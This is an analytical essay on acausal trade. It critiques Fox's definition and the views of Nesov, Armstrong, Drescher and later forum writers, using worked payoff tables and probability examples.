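The requirement of prediction is too weak, because it covers only what the other agent wants. Two generous civilisations in distant galaxies might each work out what the other would like and provide it, and each might do so whatever the other did. Both would benefit, so they would satisfy the definition, but they would have exchanged gifts rather than traded. Fox's longer description adds the missing condition: each agent knows that if it defects, the other will probably know this and defect too, and likewise if it cooperates. Dai and Yudkowsky had argued about this dependence between choices in 2009.

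The definition also says only that the agents "might" have no contact, so read literally it includes ordinary trade between neighbours who know each other well. Fox's description is stricter and begins with two agents who cannot interact at all. They may be too far apart for light to pass between them, or in separate branches of a quantum multiverse, or in "impossible possible worlds" that are only a way of modelling probabilities. But Fox also includes an agent in the other's future, whom the earlier agent can affect. In a forum discussion, the article's author explained why such a case needs more than the ordinary account of trade. A shareholder can expect a dividend because courts enforce it. An AI created after its builders have done it a favour gains nothing at that point by repaying them, so the builders need some other reason to expect repayment.

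Finally, an agent may have to estimate the probability that a partner exists, and a lower probability reduces the expected gain from a trade. With the payoffs used for Nesov's fork, an agent loses 1 unit by giving and gains 3 from a partner's gift. Trading with a partner who is certain to match the agent's choice is then worthwhile only if the probability that the partner exists is above one third.

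Fox suggests that a superintelligence could infer that others exist, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal and agents therefore tend to acquire it. This is a reason to expect existing agents to become more intelligent, but it doesn't show how many there are or what they want, and a trader needs to know both.

### Partners who are not alike

Fox presents acausal trade as a step beyond Hofstadter's superrationality, and illustrates superrationality with one of Hofstadter's games. Each of twenty players, who don't know each other's identities, can ask for a billion dollars but gets it only if nobody else asks. Players who reason alike would get nothing if they all asked or all kept quiet, so each should ask with probability one in twenty. The chance that exactly one player asks is then (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38 percent, and each player's expected winnings are about $19 million.

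A player who treats the other nineteen players' choices as fixed would reason differently. If each of them asks with probability one in twenty, there is a 38 percent chance that none of them does, so definitely asking is worth about $377 million on average. If everyone reasons this way, everyone asks and nobody gets anything. Hofstadter's answer works because each player expects the others to follow the same argument. Drescher's agents likewise had to be identical or similar.

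In acausal trade, Fox writes, the agents need not be similar, want the same things, or know what the other is like. Fox lists four ways in which one might still predict the other:

- They know or guess each other's source code.
- They know that they have similar minds, so each one's own thinking approximates the other's.
- They simulate each other, or work out each other's behaviour analytically.
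- They know only that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain goal, and that it can use resources to pursue that goal.

Drescher had already relied on similarity between minds, so that method can't extend the idea. Knowing a partner's code or simulating it would work between very different agents, as FairBot shows, but an agent with no direct evidence that its partner exists has no code to examine. It can at best imagine a range of programs and weight them by likelihood. For the most distant partners, Fox's claim to have gone beyond Drescher therefore depends heavily on the last method, in which an agent predicts another from little more than the other's goal and competence.

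### An agent that wants time and an agent that wants space

In Fox's example, program T serves a goal for which time is the most valuable resource, and program S serves one for which space is. Either program may end up in a universe with plenty of time or in one with plenty of space. In a space-rich universe, T can do little for its goal, but S could do a great deal for its own. T can therefore run S's program there in exchange for S running T's program in a time-rich universe.

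Fox gives no figures, so suppose that either T or S controls a universe that suits either T or S, and that the four combinations are equally likely. A program produces 10 units of what it values when it runs in a universe that suits it, and 1 unit otherwise. Trading means handing over any universe that suits the other program better. The table lists T's expected utility first.

| | S never hands over | S trades |
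|---|---|---|
| **T never hands over** | 2.75, 2.75 | 5.25, 2.5 |
| **T trades** | 2.5, 5.25 | 5, 5 |

If neither trades, T gets 10 units in one situation and 1 in another, an average of 2.75 over the four situations. If both trade, T gets 10 units in both time-rich situations, an average of 5. Whatever S does, T averages 0.25 more if it never hands anything over.

This is Nesov's fork with extra situations that don't affect the decision. Each program earns 2.5 from controlling the universe that suits it, whatever the two of them do elsewhere. Subtracting that leaves the payoffs of the fork with U1 = 1 and U2 = 10, except that each world has probability one quarter instead of one half. T should trade if doing so raises the probability that S trades by more than one tenth.

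Nesov had simply stipulated that each agent can produce more of what the other values. Fox's example explains why this can happen. Either agent may end up in surroundings that suit the other's goal better than its own. The idea was still current in April 2026, when Zach Stein-Perlman proposed, in a post listed under *Acausal Trade*, that universes specialise in the goods where they have the greatest comparative advantage.

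Trade is even easier when the agents' goals hardly compete. In one post from his 2017 *Acausal Trade* series, Stuart Armstrong describes the ideal partners as an agent that likes staples and an agent that likes green things. Both make green staples. If the first gives up one staple in a hundred to paint the rest green, and the second gives up one green object in a hundred to make the rest into staples, each loses 1 unit and gains 99. A link of little more than 1 percent between their choices would then be enough for trade.

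Fox concedes that agents with complicated goals may be unable to identify any partner with a meaningful chance of existing. Such an agent could do small favours for many possible partners, weighted by each partner's probability of existing. Fox expects the favours given and received to balance well enough to benefit everyone as the agents become more intelligent, but offers no argument for this. Greater intelligence would help an agent calculate the weights, but it would not guarantee that many recipients would return the favours.

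Fox also states that the weaker side must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger one. Even a much weaker side can meet this condition, because the stronger side can give less in return. Suppose the time-rich universe that S controls is only a hundredth of the normal size. By handing it over, S loses 0.01 units and gives T 0.1. If T hands over 5 percent of a full-sized space-rich universe in return, it loses 0.05 and gives S 0.5. Both gain, despite the difference in size. A weak partner has nothing useful to offer only if cooperating requires the stronger one to give up some minimum amount, as it did for Nelson's unfriendly AI.

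### The best program for a goal

Fox avoids treating T and S as people by asking which program, out of all possible strings of code, would best achieve T's goal. That program is supposed to trade, provided each side concludes that the best case is one where the other has the "trading" feature.

In the table, T gets its best result, 5.25, when S trades and T does not. Each program's trading feature benefits the other program, so someone choosing T's code with S's code held fixed would leave the feature out. Trading is the best choice for T only if S's behaviour depends on what T's code does, so finding the best program for T requires knowing something about the programs it will meet.

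No program is best against every opponent. *Reframing acausal trolling as acausal patronage*, a 2024 post by StrivingForLegibility, describes TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with an unconditional defector. PrudentBot has the opposite rule, so no program can satisfy both. Whatever program a designer chooses, some opponent will defect against it and cooperate with a different program. The designer therefore has to estimate how common each kind of opponent is among the minds that exist. The choice is easy if PrudentBots are likely and TrollBots are rare.

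### Is acausal trade a special case of UDT?

Fox calls acausal trade a special case of updateless decision theory (UDT) or of a variant such as functional decision theory. A trade between two agents isn't strictly a case of UDT, which is a way of choosing, so Fox presumably means that agents trade acausally by reasoning as UDT recommends.

Nesov's fork calls for this kind of reasoning, because each agent has to give weight to the other's world despite knowing that it is not actual. But jsalvatier's distant civilisations all exist, so one of them could take account of everything it has observed and still treat its own choice as evidence about what the others choose. Evidential decision theory would be enough for that. The agents need some way to recognise that their choices are linked, but they don't always have to ignore what they have learned.

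UDT is also not sufficient for acausal trade. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* explained that updateless choice is the best way to use existing coordination, such as among an agent's copies or between its present and future selves, but does not establish coordination among agents who have never thought about each other. This was the gap in Dai's 2009 theory, which specified what A should do given a description of how B's choice depended on A's, but did not provide that description.

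Fox writes that an agent's decision to cooperate or defect "constitutes strong Bayesian evidence" of what the other will do, so the agent is better off cooperating. This is true of copies, but Fox's account of UDT makes it easy to miss that the claim needs an argument when the partners are neither identical nor similar. Fox also describes the agents' algorithms as "causal nodes", whereas Dai had based the theory on logical consequences because nothing causal connects S to S′.

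One reader of the republished article called it "full of dubious assertions" and hoped to revise it after finishing a dissertation, but soon admitted that this was too harsh and praised the article's organisation. Another reader wondered whether acausal trade was just ordinary expected utility maximisation applied to parts of the universe that nobody can observe. Someone replied that causal decision theory gives the right answer if an agent expects someone to simulate its future self, but the wrong one if the simulation is of its past or present self. The two approaches therefore recommend different actions even when they use the same probabilities and goals.

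### Symmetry without dependence

Fox argues for cooperation between agents who know each other only as powerful optimisers. If one could get the best result by defecting, then by symmetry so could the other. Both would then defect and do worse than if they had cooperated, so mutual cooperation is optimal "under certain assumptions".

The first part of this argument shows that the agents can't both get the best result by defecting, but not that either should cooperate. If two agents are in identical positions, mutual defection is as symmetric as mutual cooperation. An agent has a reason to prefer cooperation only if its choice helps determine which of these happens, which requires the other agent's choice to depend on its own. Symmetry between their situations doesn't create that dependence.

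With the figures from Fox's example, suppose T knows that S is a powerful optimiser in a position exactly like its own. T thinks 5 percent of such optimisers would match its choice, while the other 95 percent follow causal decision theory and never hand over a universe. If T trades, it expects 2.5 + 0.05 × 2.5, or about 2.63. If it doesn't, it expects 2.75. If 20 percent would match its choice, trading would be worth 3, so T should trade. The game is equally symmetrical in both cases, and only the proportion of partners whose choice is linked to T's differs.

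Fox adds the qualification that both agents must be clever enough to predict each other and then to trade, because if one will defect anyway and the other foresees it, neither cooperates.

### Cheating at the last moment

A common objection is that an agent could wait until its partner has committed, then back out. Fox replies that a sufficiently intelligent partner would have predicted this decision too, however late the agent makes it.

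The partner need not be especially good at predicting. Suppose S predicts T's final decision correctly with probability *p*, and trades if it expects T to trade. S then trades with probability *p* if T trades, and with probability 1 − *p* if T backs out. Backing out therefore lowers the chance that S trades by 2*p* − 1, which exceeds one tenth when *p* is above 55 percent. Above that level, T loses more by backing out than it gains.

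In a later discussion of trade across a multiverse, a participant added that agents in different universes never reach a point where cheating would make sense. A traveller who has promised to pay for a lift can break the promise once the driver has taken them to town. But an agent whose partner is in another universe can't wait for the partner to go first, because it never sees the partner comply and "there's no time-relation between your actions".

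That rules out a last moment, but T still has to decide whether to keep its universe, and is as tempted to as before. Fox's reply works when the partner predicts T in particular and acts on the prediction. But a partner who can only predict agents of T's general kind will do the same thing whether or not T is an exception.

Armstrong's series contains such an exception. A community chooses one member to decide how it will deal with distant agents, and by coincidence that person's way of deciding is unconnected to everyone else's. Distant agents can know what people are generally like, but not who was chosen. They will treat humanity the same way whatever that person does, so the person may as well defect. A community can't plan to exploit this, because the planning would make the exception predictable.

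### Caring about what one will never meet

Fox also considers the objection that an agent can't care about things it will never interact with and that may not even exist. Fox replies that people do this all the time. They care about strangers in distant countries, wish that people who died long ago had not suffered, and grow attached to fictional characters. They may be upset to read that someone has destroyed an ancient artefact, even if they also read that it never existed.

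The artefact is the most useful of these examples because it shows concern for something that may not exist. But people are bothered because the artefact might have been real. Nesov's fork requires something closer to protecting an artefact known to be imaginary, and few people would give up much to do that.

The objection is also slightly wrong about what T needs to care about, which is whether its own goal is achieved in a universe it doesn't control, and not S itself.

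edgecase64, who wrote the March 2026 post *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, made a similar appeal to ordinary morality, asking why something that mattered should cease to matter if someone moved it a light year to the left. A reader answered, "because then it wouldn't exist, of course!" and complained that such arguments use a theory of what exists to support moral intuitions.

### The Effective Altruism Forum's definition

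An editor started the EA Forum's own entry on acausal trade in December 2020 (EA Forum, 2020), and two others revised its definition three times between March 2021 and March 2023. Every version describes acausal trade as "speculative", a word that is not in Fox's definition.

| Date | Editor | Who can trade acausally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Aaron Gertler | Agents who predict each other's decisions accurately enough |
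| March 2021 | MichaelA | Agents who do so without being able to communicate or affect each other, and accurately enough to cooperate |
| March 2022 | Pablo | As before, but accurately enough to act in ways that benefit one another |
| March 2023 | Pablo | Two agents without causal contact, who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it |

The first version of the definition would have covered trade between two shopkeepers who have known each other for years. MichaelA added the condition that the parties have no contact, explaining in the edit note that partners in causal trade can also predict each other well. Pablo later adopted part of the LessWrong wording, calling it "clearer".

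The final version is stricter than Fox's about contact, since the agents must be unable to affect each other. But it requires them to predict each other's wants, whereas the earlier versions required them to predict each other's decisions. The two generous civilisations fit the definition again, although neither's choice depends on the other's.

### Partners who will meet later

Two agents who cannot interact when they make their decisions may still interact afterwards. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, compared a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of yourself in the next room with one against a copy in the next universe. In both cases, neither player can influence the other's decision, but only the copy in the next room will interact with you after you have both decided. Armstrong proposed the name "fully" acausal trade for cases where the agents never interact, even after deciding.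 He drew the distinction because a method he had devised for preventing acausal trade worked in the next-universe case but failed in the next-room case.

Daniel Kokotajlo preferred to call the next-room case "pre-causal acausal trade", since the underlying phenomenon seemed exactly the same as in truly acausal trade. The copies do predict each other in the same way, but their reasons for keeping the deal may differ. Fox had written that agents in "truly acausal trade" can't rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. Copies who will soon meet may be able to rely on all three, so their cooperation is weaker evidence that prediction alone can sustain a deal.

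### Shrinking networks and partners who never exist

Armstrong began his 2017 series by admitting that he had never really understood acausal trade. He modelled it with agents in separate rooms, who never meet and may not know how many rooms there are or who is in them. Each acts only in its own room, but can give up some of what it wants there to produce something another agent wants.

In the model, uncertainty about partners compounds. Suppose there are two possible agents, and a gift worth *x* to the other leaves the giver *x*²/2 worse off, so each additional unit is harder to give. Each agent knows that it exists itself and thinks the other exists with probability *q*. They split the gains equally, so each gives until it would lose more from giving the next unit than the *q* units it expects in return. Each therefore gives *q*, loses *q*²/2 by doing so, and expects to receive *q* × *q*,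 for a net gain of *q*²/2.

| Chance that the other exists | Each gives | Each one's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.005 |

When the chance falls to a tenth, the gain falls to a hundredth, which Armstrong called the "double decrease". There are fewer partners to receive from, and those that remain give less because they expect less. The network shrinks further if agents are too unusual for others to guess at, have incompatible goals or ideas of fairness, or were built to refuse such deals. But there could be so many possible agents that plenty of trade takes place anyway.

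The result depends on each agent taking its own existence into account. Another post in the series, *Acausal Trade: full decision algorithms*, contrasts this with "waiting souls" who agree on terms before anyone knows which agents will exist. A soul weighs an uncertain loss against an equally uncertain return. If both agents are equally likely to exist, each promises to give 1 unit if it exists, however small *q* is. The expected gain is then *q*/2, which falls only in proportion to *q*, so there is no double decrease.

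The difference is greatest when the two agents can't both exist. Once A finds that it exists, the probability that B does is zero, and in Armstrong's main model A gives nothing. This is the situation in Nesov's fork and the example of the Friendly AI and the paperclip maximizer. Fox's article allows for trade between possible worlds that exclude each other, but in Armstrong's model the partners have no reason to carry it out unless they decide as waiting souls would.

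In *Acausal Trade: universal utility, or selling non-existence insurance too late*, Armstrong argued that an agent that exists has no reason to trade with one that doesn't. In his example, Omega tells you that there was an even chance that someone with radically different values would have been born in your place. Under a deal with that person, whichever of you existed would do something for the other's values, as a kind of insurance. But you can only buy this insurance once you exist, and by then you have nothing to gain. An agent that expects to meet Nesov's coin-tossing Omega can profit by committing in advance to pay, whereas an agent can't commit to anything before it exists.

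Armstrong allowed for exceptions. You might agree if you suspected you were a simulation negotiating on behalf of an agent yet to be born, or if a large network of agents enforced such deals. You might also agree if every possible world were real and you cared about worlds where you don't exist, but he regarded that as "classical acausal trade", no different from trade with distant parts of our own world.

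This is a serious problem for the argument from reflective consistency that Nesov used to defend his fork. Armstrong pointed out that an agent which refuses the insurance never gets a reason to change its mind. An agent built to honour such deals, and to value what happens in other possible worlds, has no reason to change either. Both are stable, so stability can't show which is right. Whoever builds the agent has to choose, and Armstrong thought that people don't owe anything to the beings who might have existed instead of them, so they need not build agents that honour such deals.

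### What the word covers in 2025 and 2026

The article has not settled the meaning of the term. The list of posts under *Acausal Trade* includes one by Aram Ebtekar from September 2025, titled *Help me understand: how do multiverse acausal trades work?* In one discussion of the subject, a participant had heard that AI safety researchers should consider trades across Tegmark's multiverse. Another asked which trades these were supposed to be, and thought such trade "fine and valid" but not important for AI safety.

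edgecase64 objected to the word itself, because "acausal" describes a trade only by what it is not. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* instead distinguishes trades based on interaction from trades based on information. In an ordinary trade, the parties interact at the start, to learn what each wants, and again at the end, to check that each has delivered. Some trades lack one of these steps. The ones people call acausal lack both, and the parties rely on whatever evidence they have.

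The post's main example is a historian who discovers that a lost civilisation cared a lot about having apples in particular places, and would donate to charity in return. The historian thinks there may still be a descendant of that civilisation who would send $50 to a favourite charity if an apple were in the right spot. If the apple costs $1, putting it there is worthwhile if doing so raises the chance of a donation by more than 2 percentage points.

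A commenter replied that the example leaves out the difficult part. The descendant will presumably check for the apple, so the apple causes the donation. In a trade between universes, the descendant would donate only because they believed the historian had probably placed an apple. The historian then seems to get the donation either way and can keep the apple. To avoid this, the descendant's belief must somehow depend on what the historian actually does, and nothing in the example makes it do so.

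Another reader thought that examples with two agents who model each other in detail were misleading, because real partners would know nothing about each other beyond what they could deduce from a general theory of the universe. Civilisations that care about apples might make up one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the possibilities, and half of those might want the spot kept clear. An agent that considers the two preferences equally likely has no reason to put an apple there, and can't spare the computing power to find out which is slightly more common.

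Others wanted to broaden the term. One forum contributor called complete separation an "edge case", and argued that ordinary trade and coordination between ancestors and descendants already involve acausal reasoning, because people base their behaviour on predictions of what others will do. Fox had said much the same about ordinary trade. But causal decision theory can explain most of these cases on its own. A shopkeeper who expects customers to return has a causal reason to be honest, so the success of everyday trade is little evidence that agents in separate universes could trade.

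The commenter who had separated using coordination from establishing it proposed starting instead with a shared contract, a program that each agent would agree to let influence its actions. Agents would choose the contract because it suited their values, without knowing exactly what it would require them to do. Once they had signed, the contract could select a policy for all of them together based on who the signatories were, much as a UDT agent picks a policy for all its copies. Each signatory would therefore affect the others through the contract. But agents in different universes can't communicate, so they would each have to arrive at the same program independently.
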